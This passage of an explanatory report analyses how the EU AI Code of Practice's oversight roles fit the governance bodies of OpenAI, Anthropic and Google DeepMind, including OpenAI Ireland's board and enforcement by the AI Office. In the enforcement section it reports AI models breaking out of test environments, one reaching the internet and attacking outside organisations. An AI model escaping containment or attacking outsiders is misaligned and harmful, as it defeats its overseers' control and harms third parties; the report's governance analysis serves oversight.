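# How the EU Code's Oversight Roles Fit the Governance Bodies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

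## The Code, the AI Act and how these companies are governed

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that develop large AI models and offer them in the European Union. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, published it on 10 July 2025 to help those companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. Two of its three chapters deal with transparency and copyright. Under the third, the Safety and Security Chapter, the developer of a very capable model should decide who oversees the risks that the model poses to society, who manages them, who supports and monitors the managers, and who assures the overseers that the arrangement is adequate. From here on, "the Code" means that chapter.

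When Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code, they already had governance bodies of their own design, including a trust that elects directors, a nonprofit's safety committee and internal review councils. Matching those bodies to the Code's oversight roles requires some knowledge of European law and of mostly American company law.

### What the AI Act asks and what the Code adds

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other firms can build into their products. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are clear examples. Any company that places such a model on the EU market (a "provider") must document it and have a copyright policy. Providers of models "with systemic risk" have further obligations. Systemic risk is risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and could cause widespread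 harm, for instance to public health, public security or fundamental rights. The Act uses training computation as a proxy for this risk, so a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations counts as having systemic risk unless its provider convinces the Commission otherwise.

The experts who chaired the drafting say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these duties, and they warn that hundreds of models may pass the threshold within a few years. Their statement opens the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the Code's text. The worry does not apply to the three companies here, because the chairs named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models.

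Article 55 of the Act gives these providers four duties. They must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). They must assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. They must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack. The article does not mention boards, committees or officers.

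The Code adds detail to the duties in Article 55 of the Act. For example, it requires signatories to report an incident within two days if a model's involvement led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days if it led to a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten if it led to a death. The Code's glossary also counts "governance mitigations" among the ways of reducing systemic risk, alongside safety and security measures, and Commitment 8 sets out the four oversight roles. Each signatory must describe how it has allocated these roles in its Framework, the document that lays out its risk management. On this reading, a company that cannot say who is responsible for a risk has not fully met Article 55. The reading is plausible, but it comes from the Code rather than the Act. A provider could in principle meet Article 55 with a quite different internal structure,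 if it could persuade the AI Office that the structure worked.

Signing the Code gives a company an easier way to prove that it complies with the AI Act. The European Commission's web page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, calls the Code an adequate voluntary tool for this purpose and promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than other methods would bring. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that, for companies that adhere to the Code, the Commission concentrates its enforcement on checking that adherence. A company that does not sign must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code's. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. Signatories can withdraw at any time. The AI Office will review the Code at least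 every two years, and signatories can then choose whether to sign the updated text.

A signatory therefore does not break the law merely by having a structure that departs from the four roles. But it can no longer rely on the Code to show compliance on that point, and must argue its case much as a non-signatory would. Its promise still carries some legal weight because, under the Act, the Commission must take commitments under a code of practice into account when it sets a fine.

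How much the roles demand is debatable, and the Commission has conceded that the text needs explaining. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which its technology department published on 28 October, covers only Commitment 8. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which contains the four roles, because "the need for clarification is greatest here". The report interprets the measure using its wording, the surrounding law and its purpose, compares the result with practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with recommendations and a checklist. The Code says that signatories will read it in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the AI Act, but it is unclear whether a legal analysis with recommendations counts as such guidance.

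### Who signed

In September 2026, the Commission's list of signatories had 21 companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, IBM, Mistral AI and Cohere. xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. The list has shrunk since Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported the first signatures.

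Some of the 21 signatories may not have the four roles in place, because a provider with no systemic-risk model and no plan to build one can sign the Code without adopting this chapter. The list does not show which of the smaller firms did so. This uncertainty does not apply to Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign the Code, and it still had not signed in September 2026. Neither had the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek. In the summer of 2026 Meta accepted a different European code, which covers the labelling of AI-made content and not systemic risk, so headlines from that time can mislead (De Biase, 2026, *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*).

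### Boards, committees and parent companies

A board of directors is responsible for a company as a whole. In an ordinary American corporation, the shareholders elect the directors. The board hires and can dismiss the chief executive, approves the largest decisions, such as a merger or a new issue of shares, and oversees management. Most directors of a large company have other jobs and meet only a few times a year, so they know mainly what the executives tell them, and the Code's assurance role exists to give them a second source of information.

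American courts expected directors to monitor the central safety risk of their business before the EU Code was written. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak. The Supreme Court of Delaware, the state whose law governs Anthropic, OpenAI's company and Google's parent Alphabet, let a shareholder's suit go ahead because the board allegedly had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety. A board that made some real effort will usually meet the court's standard, since a plaintiff has to show bad faith.

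Boards do much of their work through committees, which are small groups of directors assigned a particular subject. The most common is the audit committee, which American stock exchanges require listed companies such as Alphabet to have. Its members must be independent directors, meaning they have no job at the company and no other tie that would compromise their judgement. Under Delaware law, only directors can sit on a committee that exercises the board's powers. A council of employees that advises on safety is therefore not a board committee, however senior its members are and whatever the company calls it.

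Countries differ in how they separate running a company from supervising it. Companies in the United States and Britain have a single board, where the chief executive and perhaps one or two other executives sit with outside directors. Large German companies have a management board that runs the business and a supervisory board that appoints and oversees the management board's members. Nobody may sit on both boards at once.

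The AI Act places its duties on a provider, which is one entity within a group of companies, and the directors with real power may sit in another. A subsidiary is a company controlled by another company, its parent, which usually owns most or all of its shares. The subsidiary is a separate legal person with its own contracts and debts and often its own board, but the parent picks that board and can replace it. A parent or a nonprofit can also control a company through a special class of shares that carries the right to appoint directors, while other investors own most of the economic value.

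Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are also public benefit corporations, which Alphabet is not. This is a Delaware form of for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests against that benefit and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. The form legally protects directors who put safety ahead of profit. Outsiders gain very little from it, because only shareholders can sue over the balancing, and those who sue generally need to hold at least 2% of the shares between them. The form adds no governing body to the usual board and officers, so it does not by itself fill any of the Code's four roles.

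### Why the Code speaks of a "management body"

The Code refers to a "management body", a term that can cover both a Californian company with one board and a German company with two. The Code's glossary defines it as "a corporate organ appointed pursuant to national law" with the power to perform an executive and a supervisory function. The executive function is to set the organisation's strategy, objectives and overall direction and to manage it from day to day. The supervisory function is to oversee and monitor the executives' decisions. Depending on national law, different people within the body or distinct parts of it may perform the two functions.

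EU banking law has used nearly the same wording since 2013. Its drafters said they wanted to cover every board structure in the member states without favouring any, and the Code's drafters probably borrowed the wording for the same reason.

The definition fits a German company well, because the supervisory board has the supervisory function and the management board has the executive one. In an American company, the board, or one of its committees, has the supervisory function when it oversees management. The executive function is harder to place. Most senior executives of an American corporation are officers who are appointed by the board but do not sit on it, so strictly they belong to no "management body". The glossary also assigns setting strategy to the executive function, but in practice American boards share that job with the chief executive. The sensible reading is that the executive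 function means the top managers who run the company, whether or not they hold a board seat. The Code's interpretation clause supports this reading, because under it signatories are to read every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk.

The phrase "appointed pursuant to national law" is harder to apply, because it describes a board of directors well but fits poorly with a body that a company has created for itself. Under the Code, such a body could still qualify as "another suitable independent body (such as a council or board)", and several of the harder questions about Anthropic and OpenAI depend on how broadly those words are read.

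### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but nobody could enforce them until 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced. The AI Office can now demand documents and information under Article 91 of the Act. If those prove insufficient, or if the Act's Scientific Panel of independent experts raises an alert about a systemic risk, the Office can evaluate a model itself under Article 92. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the right to request access to the model, including its source code, the most significant part of that power. Under Article 93, the Commission can require corrective measures, up to withdrawing a model from the market.

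Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with more than €500 million in turnover. A company can be fined for breaching Article 55, and also for failing to comply with a request or answering it inaccurately, which WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, warns may itself trigger enforcement. The blog advises companies to decide in advance who is responsible for the reply. A regulation in force since 10 August 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, sets the procedure, including a company's right to see the file and to respond in writing to preliminary findings.

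The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission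 was preparing formal investigations of both companies that could open in December or January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson who said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. As of 6 December 2026, no formal investigation was public. These reports do not name Google as a target.

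It is uncertain whether the Act covers the incidents. It exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and lawyers have argued that both breaches fall within the exemption. Bloomberg's sources say the Commission could treat the breaches as failures of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 of the Act gives that theory some support, because it lists development among the sources of the systemic risks that a provider must assess. The Code covers the period before release more explicitly, but it is voluntary and cannot extend the Act's scope.

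The reported subjects of the inquiries do not include internal governance. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, named three topics: security (including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of), external evaluation, and monitoring of how models are used. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission also wanted more detail on the breaches and whether they hit any organisation in the EU.

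Governance could still matter indirectly. If a company is accused of assessing a risk badly, an investigator will next want to know who was responsible for the assessment and who was supposed to check it. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the AI Office cannot see this kind of evidence, because providers don't have to disclose choices such as when to stop testing as decisions. That is too pessimistic for signatories, because the Code requires them to record the "key decisions" in their risk assessment and mitigation and to give the AI Office that record on request.

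## What each role requires of a body or an officer

Measure 8.1 of the Code sets a general duty and describes one way of meeting it. Signatories must "clearly define responsibilities" for systemic risk at every level of the company and allocate them "as suitable for the Signatories' governance structure and organisational complexity". The measure, in the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, then matches each of the four roles with a particular kind of body or officer. A signatory that makes all four assignments is presumed to have fulfilled the measure. The general duty, the presumption and the AI Act are separate, and a company can fail one without failing the others.

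### The basic duty, the presumption and the Act

The basic duty requires every role to exist but leaves open who holds it. The measure introduces the four responsibilities with the words "This includes", and under the Code's glossary "including" marks the minimum that a term requires. A company in which nobody provides assurance therefore fails the basic duty, whatever its structure. The measure lists the levels of an organisation that can take part: the directors (or another suitable independent body) as overseers, the top executives, the operational teams and, "if available", internal and external assurance providers. It does not tie a role to a level, so a company could leave oversight with its full board, or make an operational safety team responsible for support and monitoring, and argue that the arrangement suits it.

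The presumption has much more specific conditions, and a signatory that makes only three of the four assignments does not qualify for it. Leaving oversight with the full board, for instance, is probably not enough, because the presumption requires "a specific committee" or a suitable independent body. Signatories must also make the assignments "as appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models", and the glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating those risks. Assigning oversight to a committee that never meets would probably not satisfy that condition. In ordinary legal usage, contrary evidence can also defeat a presumption, although the Code does not specify what evidence would be enough.

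The presumption concerns only Measure 8.1. Article 55 of the Act, as given in the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, lets providers rely on a code of practice until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Providers that comply with such a standard will be presumed to conform with the Act itself, but *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025), from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, points out that adhering to the Code brings no such presumption. Providers that follow neither must show "alternative adequate means of compliance".

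So a company that has not made all four assignments cannot use the presumption, but it can still fulfil Measure 8.1 by showing that its own allocation is clear and suits its structure. If it cannot show that, it has broken a commitment that it signed. To find a breach of Article 55, the AI Office would still have to establish that the company assessed or mitigated its risks inadequately. A company can also make all four assignments and still assess its risks badly.

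The European Commission has said that if a signatory does not implement every commitment immediately after signing, the AI Office will presume good faith and will not necessarily treat the commitments as broken. It gave the example of cybersecurity measures, which take time to implement. By December 2026, more than a year after the first signatures, a company would find it hard to explain why it still needed time to give a committee a mandate.

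### Where the four roles come from

The Code's roles follow the Three Lines Model of the Institute of Internal Auditors. In that model, the managers who run the business own its risks (the first line), specialists such as a risk department support and check them (the second line), and internal auditors, who report to the board, examine the work of both (the third line). In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) describes internal audit as organisationally independent from senior management and as the board's source of assurance. The Code's ownership, support and assurance roles correspond to the three lines, and its oversight role to the board.

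The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) cited the model openly, listing a Chief Risk Officer, an audit or risk committee, and an internal audit function that reports directly to the committee as possible indicators of compliance. Some stakeholders found this too prescriptive, partly because they took the indicators to be compulsory. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) replaced the indicators with a presumption and called its contents "specific (though not exclusive) ways" of showing compliance. That wording is still good evidence that a company may fulfil the measure with a different structure.

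Under the third draft, a signatory could qualify for the presumption either by making the four assignments or by following one of several recognised standards, including ISO 31000, the American NIST AI Risk Management Framework and the Three Lines Model itself. The final Code removed the second option. A company can still cite ISO 31000, since a recital allows reliance on international standards "to the extent they cover the provisions of this Chapter", but following it no longer qualifies the company for the presumption. The final Code also loosened several of the assignments, most of all the one for oversight.

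### Ownership and support: executives only

Under the presumption, the risk owners are "suitable members of the management body in its executive function" who also run the activities that create the risk. The Code's examples are a Head of Research and a Head of Product. They manage the risks and the response to serious incidents, and they must have delegated lower-level responsibilities to operational managers, such as those in charge of a research domain or a product. Owners have a conflict of interest because they manage risks that their own activities create, but they are also best placed to reduce those risks because they can postpone a training run or change a product. A safety committee therefore cannot be the owner, nor can a chief safety officer with no authority over research or products.

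The support and monitoring role goes to at least one other executive, who "must not also be responsible" for core business activities that may produce systemic risk, which the Code illustrates with research and product development. This is the only outright ban on combining jobs in Measure 8.1. It rules out a head of research who also runs the safety programme, and a chief executive, who is responsible for everything. The ban does not cover reporting lines, so a safety chief who reports to the head of research would comply with its wording, though that arrangement would weaken the monitoring the role is meant to provide.

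The support executive is also responsible for "conducting risk assessments". This overlaps with the role of the owners, who manage the whole assessment process. The sensible division is for the owners to ensure that assessments happen and to act on the results, while the support executive is responsible for the assessments themselves. If the research division tests its own models and the support executive only receives a copy of the results, the company has not given the support executive this responsibility.

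If the executive function covers all top managers, neither role requires a seat on the board. The Code's examples support that reading, because one of the two titles it suggests for the support role is "Vice President, Safety & Security Framework", and a vice president is almost never a director. A senior manager in the company's top leadership should therefore qualify, but someone several levels down should not, even if that person does all the work.

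Under the presumption, a council or trust may take the place of a board committee, but no council may take the place of the executives. The drafters allowed flexibility at board level because they wanted the commitment to suit organisations of different sizes and types, according to their notes to the third draft. The notes do not explain why the executive roles stayed rigid. The likely reason is that only an executive can direct staff from day to day, and spreading this power across a committee would make it harder to tell who had failed to use it. A company with unusual executive arrangements can still rely on the basic duty, which lists operational teams among the possible holders of responsibility.

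### Assurance

The Code is least specific about who provides assurance. It assigns this role to "a relevant party", such as a Chief Audit Executive, a Head of Internal Audit or a sub-committee, with support from "an internal audit function, or equivalent" and from external assurance as appropriate. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) conclude in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that the Code lets companies choose how to source and structure the function. Companies could hire their own auditors, outsource the work or do both.

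The third draft ruled out assurance by someone who works for the executives under review, because it required the internal audit function to be "organisationally independent" from executive management. It also required the function's work to follow industry best practices. The final text has neither requirement. The better reading is that "assurance" still implies independence, at least for the person who signs the assurance report, because people who assess their own work cannot give the board a second source of information. If the deletion were read as giving up independence, the support executive could audit their own work. But the deletion does make it easier for a company to defend an audit team that depends on management for its budget or office space.

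Outside tests of a model are not enough to show that a company fills the assurance role. A laboratory that tests whether a model can help to build a weapon provides evidence about that model, but does not assess whether the company chose the right tests, acted on the results or followed its own Framework. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that the assurance AI developers obtain extends to governance and organisational controls of this kind.

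### Oversight without a veto

The Code presumes that a company meets the oversight requirement if it assigns oversight to a specific committee of the directors, such as a risk or audit committee, or to "one or multiple suitable independent bodies (such as councils or boards)". The third draft accepted only a committee. The final wording lets a company divide oversight between bodies, which creates a risk that each will assume another is watching. Small companies may assign oversight mainly to a single director, and their requirements for the support and assurance roles are also lighter.

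The overseer supervises "processes and measures", but Measure 8.1 does not give it a vote on individual models. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with a model only after determining that the risks are acceptable, but the company decides who makes that determination. Its Model Report, the document it gives the AI Office for each model, must describe how it decided to proceed. Under the glossary, a Framework or Model Report is "confirmed" once it has the approvals required "under the applicable governance procedures", which are the company's own. Signatories must also disclose whether outside actors influence these decisions. The second draft contained an earlier version of that rule and specified that the commitment "does not require such involvement or authorisation".

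An overseer should be able to question the executives, get answers and take an unresolved concern to somebody who can act on it. The Code can hardly require other kinds of overseer to have a veto, because its standard overseer, an ordinary board committee, may only have the power to make recommendations to the full board.

Overseers' access to information is the weaker point in the final text. The second draft would have given overseers at least everything the company documents for the AI Office. The third draft would have required companies to send them each assessment of the Framework's adequacy within five business days. The final text keeps neither rule for large companies. It leaves only the assurance role and Measure 8.2, under which everyone with a role must have appropriate staff, money, computing power and "access to information and knowledge".

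Measure 8.2 also requires the "management bodies" to oversee this allocation of resources, and here the Code does not mention a suitable independent body as an alternative. If a company gives risk oversight to an outside council, its directors must therefore still ensure that the council and the other role holders have the resources they need.

### How independent is a "suitable independent body"?

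The Code does not define "suitable" or "independent" for this purpose. The body might need to be independent of the company's executives, of its shareholders or of the provider altogether. Some of the bodies AI companies have set up would meet only the first requirement.

On the lenient reading, independence from the executives is enough. The glossary defines a stricter term, "independent external", as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory. The Code uses that term for outside evaluators, but Measure 8.1 omits the word "external". Elsewhere the measure names the directors "or another suitable independent body" as overseers, and "another" implies that a supervising board is itself such a body. A board is part of the company, which pays its directors, and shareholders usually elect them, so a council that replaces the board should not have to be more independent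 than that.

Outside the Code, too, a function can be independent and still be part of the company. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) quotes the auditors' institute, which describes internal auditors as "operating independently from management". The Code's second draft took the term "management body" from Article 41 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That article requires the largest platforms to have a compliance function independent from their operational functions, but not from the company.

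The strict reading relies on the Code's purpose, because under the recital on interpretation, purposive reading is particularly important while AI develops so fast. Investors can press for the release of a risky model as easily as executives can. A body whose members lose their seats when they displease investors might not resist that pressure, so on this view it lacks the independence that matters. The strict reader can add that "independent external" is the only kind of independence the glossary defines, and that the drafters extended the presumption to councils late, presumably expecting them to be at least as robust as a committee of directors.

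The text better supports the lenient reading. If "independent" meant free from shareholders or the provider, the Code would hold a council to a standard that the board committee listed alongside it could not meet, and nothing in the drafts suggests that the drafters wanted this. But the lenient reading has a limit, because the body stands in for directors in their supervisory function. A council of employees who answer to the chief executive cannot readily do that, even if the company protects them from retaliation. Measure 8.3 refers to the "independence of staff" who assess risks, but as part of a healthy risk culture, not as a qualification for supervising their superiors.

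Mixed bodies are harder to judge because the Code does not specify what share of members may be risk owners. One or two executives should not disqualify a council, since American boards usually include the chief executive. A council with a majority of risk owners would not qualify, because they would be overseeing themselves.

The Code's purpose matters more for interpreting the word "suitable". A body can be fully independent of the executives and still oversee risk poorly because it meets once a year, has no member who understands the risks or has no mandate to examine them. The third draft used "appropriate" where the final text uses "suitable", and the final glossary defines "appropriate" as both suitable and necessary. A signatory therefore need not prove that its council is necessary, but it should be able to show that the council can do its job.

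### A checklist

The table turns these readings into questions about a particular body or officer. A company loses the presumption if the answer on mandate or membership is "no", or if the answer on independence is "no" and the overseer is not a board committee. The remaining questions concern whether the allocation works, and a "no" to any of them gives the AI Office a reason to doubt that it does. The question about power to act is an inference from the Code's purpose, because no measure states it explicitly.

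| Point | Question | Basis in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Does a charter, policy or Framework give this role to this body or officer, and does it cover systemic risk? | Measures 1.1 and 8.1 |
| Membership | Is the holder of the right kind: a board committee or independent body for oversight, top executives for ownership and support? Is the support executive free of research and product duties? | Presumption in Measure 8.1 |
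| Independence | Can the overseers and the assurance provider reach a critical conclusion without the consent of the executives under review? | "Independent body" and "assurance" in Measure 8.1 |
| Information | Do risk assessments, incident reports and audit findings reach the holder, and does the overseer have a source other than the risk owners? | Measures 8.1 and 8.2 |
| Resources | Does the holder have enough time, staff, money and, where the work needs it, computing power? | Measure 8.2 |
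| Power to act | Can the holder demand an answer, order a change or take a concern to someone who can? | Recital on interpretation |
| Written record | Could the company show the AI Office what the holder received, advised and decided, and why it chose this arrangement? | Measure 10.1 |

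## Which legal entity is the provider, and whose board counts

Applying the checklist requires knowing which company's directors and executives to examine. The AI Act's duties fall on the provider, but the safety bodies may belong to a different entity. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a committee of the nonprofit at the top of the group, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects directors of the American parent company. If the provider is an Irish subsidiary, these bodies are outside the company that has to comply.

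Article 3 of the Act defines a provider as a person or company that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. A parent that trains a model and sells access to it in Europe fits this definition. A European subsidiary that sells access to a model its parent trained in California did not develop the model itself, so it qualifies only if it had the parent develop it, for instance under a contract.

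A group still has a practical reason to present a European subsidiary as the provider. Article 54 requires a provider established outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it to keep documents and deal with the AI Office. A subsidiary established in Ireland would not need to appoint one.

### OpenAI's choice of an Irish company

OpenAI has answered this question publicly. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is the public summary of the Framework that the Code requires, and is also the company's safety framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. OpenAI (2026) explained in its 28 May announcement that the document applies parts of its older Preparedness Framework to specific legal obligations.

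Section 6 of the document, on the allocation of responsibility, is less than a page long. It states that OpenAI OpCo LLC, an American company, and OpenAI Ireland Limited maintain governance structures designed to meet the law and implement the framework. These include managing risks across the life of a model, and legal and compliance reviews. OpenAI OpCo is responsible for complying with the Californian law. OpenAI Ireland Limited "is the provider of OpenAI's GPAI-SR models in the EU" (general-purpose models with systemic risk) and is responsible for complying with the Code. Its directors "exercise systemic risk oversight under this Framework for EU purposes". The section names no committee, executive or auditor, and refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on deployment decisions.

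Section 7.1 covers changes to the framework. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG, OpenAI's internal review group), the Head of Safety Systems, the Head of Preparedness, the Chief Information Security Officer, the Chief Compliance Officer, the General Counsel and the executive leadership may all propose updates. OpenAI's legal function runs the process and determines which updates are necessary. Material updates go to both the SSC and the board of OpenAI Ireland "for oversight", and OpenAI publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days of the update. Although the section's heading includes the words "approval process", the text does not require either body's consent.

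The May text appears to be current. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published on 31 July, still relied on the framework. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policy pages, found only formatting changes to the framework's web page in September, but it does not track the document itself.

The phrase "for EU purposes" could mean that the Irish directors oversee only the risks that a model poses in Europe, or that they oversee all the risk management that the Code requires. The first reading would make little sense, because a model that can help someone build a biological weapon is equally dangerous wherever the user lives. The second fits the Code better, but it makes the job very large. According to OpenAI, the framework also covers some internal uses of its models, where a model might get around the mechanisms meant to control it. On that reading,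 the directors in Dublin would be overseeing risks that arise before any European customer has access to the model.

### The directors of OpenAI Ireland

OpenAI Ireland's *Abridged Financial Statements* for 2024, which the board approved in July 2025, list four directors: Emma Redmond, John Herlihy, Robert Wu and Michael Treacy. The board may have changed since then.

Redmond is an employee of the group. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT developer OpenAI hires new sales chief for EMEA hub in Dublin* (2026) describes her as OpenAI's head of EU privacy, the leader of its Irish company and a former chief privacy officer of Stripe. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expands Dublin presence with 250 new roles* gives her title as associate general counsel and head of OpenAI Ireland. In August, the German Bundestag's lobby register entry *OpenAI Ireland Ltd* (2026) listed her as the company's authorised representative.

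Herlihy comes from outside the group and chairs the Irish arm of the firm Consello. Consello's *John Herlihy* lists him as a non-executive director of OpenAI in Ireland who previously worked with Google, LinkedIn, Adobe and Oracle. Wu probably works for the group. The accounts show him as based in the United States, and the British company register lists a US resident of the same name as a director of OpenAI's UK subsidiary since March 2024 (Companies House's *Company Overview for OPENAI UK LTD (14367667)*), but gives no occupation. Treacy's affiliation is unclear.

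The Irish company paid €100,000 in directors' fees in 2024. This suggests at least one director was a paid outsider, since groups rarely pay their own employees extra for sitting on a subsidiary's board. Outsiders may therefore hold one or two of the four seats. Redmond's known background is in privacy and Herlihy's is in building online businesses, so neither has an obvious record in testing or securing AI models.

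### The case for an Irish board

OpenAI's arrangement is attractive mainly because the company that owes the duties also oversees how they are met. Directors of an Irish company owe it duties of care and diligence under Irish law, and if the company is responsible for complying with the Code, they cannot treat systemic risk as another company's business. The AI Office can send questions to the Irish company and get answers from people legally responsible for the provider. The members of the SSC owe their duties to an American nonprofit, which is not the provider.

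The Irish directors also have one real power, at least on paper, which is to refuse to offer a new model. The Currency's *What we know from OpenAI’s first year doing business in Ireland* reports that the Irish company became the direct provider of OpenAI's services to EU users on 15 February 2024. If its directors refused, OpenAI would have to back down, replace them or find another company to sell the model in Europe, any of which would be awkward to explain to the AI Office.

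OpenAI Ireland's finances weaken the argument about accountability. The company had net assets of €441,963 at the end of 2024. The Act's ceiling on fines is never lower than €15 million, about 34 times as much, so the parent would have to provide the money for a large fine. In competition cases the Commission can fine a parent for what its wholly owned subsidiary did. The AI Act's fines for general-purpose models apply to providers, and it is uncertain whether the Commission could hold a parent liable in the same way. OpenAI would probably pay anyway, because it would not give up its European business to avoid a fine.

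The case for the Irish board also depends on whether OpenAI Ireland is the provider, and OpenAI's designation does not bind the Commission. According to the 2024 accounts, the company earned its revenue by charging its parent for its costs plus a margin, and it acted "as an agent" in contracts with customers. These accounting terms are not tests under the AI Act, and the group may have changed its contracts since. But a company that sells as an agent does not look much like one that had a model developed and marketed it under its own name. If the Commission decided that OpenAI OpCo was the provider, section 6 would have assigned oversight to the wrong company's board.

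### What the board can know and change

OpenAI's Irish directors can oversee only what the company in San Francisco tells them. In its published framework, OpenAI commits to presenting material updates to the framework to them, but not to giving them risk assessments, the SAG's recommendations or incident reports. The full Framework, which the AI Office can see, may give the directors a right to this information. If it does not, they could know the company's rules in detail without learning whether anyone had followed them.

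The Irish company has few people who could find out independently. It had an average of 17 employees in 2024, including the directors. By the summer of 2026 the Dublin office had more than 100, according to *OpenAI announces new EU HQ and 250 additional jobs in Ireland*, a notice from IPUT Real Estate, the office's new landlord. The 250 planned jobs are in sales, engineering, user operations, human resources, finance, privacy, legal, corporate security and workplace services. Some of the engineers may work on safety, but the notice does not mention research or model evaluation.

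The directors' power to change things is weaker still. They cannot instruct the staff of OpenAI OpCo, and section 7.1 does not list them among those who may propose changes to the framework. Their main power is to refuse a European release, which comes too late for risks that arise during training and testing. Refusing a release would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026.

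Redmond, for example, is an associate general counsel in the legal function, which runs the framework's update process, and she also oversees the result as a director. This overlap is common in subsidiaries and is not a sign of bad faith, but it means the outside directors need a source of information besides Redmond, their best-informed colleague.

EU data protection law has dealt with a similar question. A company that operates across the EU can deal mainly with the national regulator in the country where it has its main establishment. In 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings those regulators together, concluded that a company's European headquarters counts as its main establishment only if it takes the decisions about data processing and has the power to have them implemented. The AI Act has no such test for providers, but the AI Office could reasonably ask whether a board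 that claims to oversee systemic risk makes any decisions and has the power to have them implemented.

### Does a full subsidiary board satisfy the presumption?

Section 6 assigns oversight to the whole board of OpenAI Ireland rather than to a committee, so the arrangement meets the presumption only if that board is a suitable independent body. OpenAI could argue that it is, because the Code lists boards as an example of such bodies. But if any full board qualified, the drafters would have had no reason to ask for a specific committee.

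The argument is even weaker for a subsidiary. An ordinary board can dismiss the executives, but the people who run a group can in practice choose the subsidiary directors who are supposed to oversee them. OpenAI Ireland, for example, has a single share, and the group controls all the votes. Employees of the Irish company also take part in the group's share plan, so any director who works there has a financial interest in the group's success. The board as a whole therefore probably does not qualify as an independent body, although a board with a majority of outside directors on fixed terms would have a better claim.

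OpenAI Ireland also cannot use the Code's lighter rules for small companies, because the EU's usual definition of a small enterprise includes the staff and turnover of the whole group. The company did count as small under Irish accounting rules in 2024.

OpenAI could easily fix the wording problem by forming a risk committee of two or three Irish directors, since the presumption sets no explicit independence test for board committees. It could also name the SSC as a second overseer, because the Code allows several. But a committee with no more information than the present board would still be open to challenge, because the presumption requires assignments that are appropriate to the risks. Without the presumption, OpenAI can still argue under the basic duty that its allocation is clear and suits its structure. Section 6 clearly identifies the overseer, but on the published text it is much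 harder to argue that the arrangement suits a company that trains its models in California.

### Claude and Gemini

For Claude, the public documents suggest two possible providers: Anthropic Ireland, Limited and its American parent. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) identifies the Irish company as the provider of Claude.ai in the EU. But that report covers content moderation on an online service, while the AI Act's duties concern the underlying model, which also reaches European businesses through Anthropic's API and other companies' cloud platforms. Anthropic could use the Irish company for the service and the American parent for the model.

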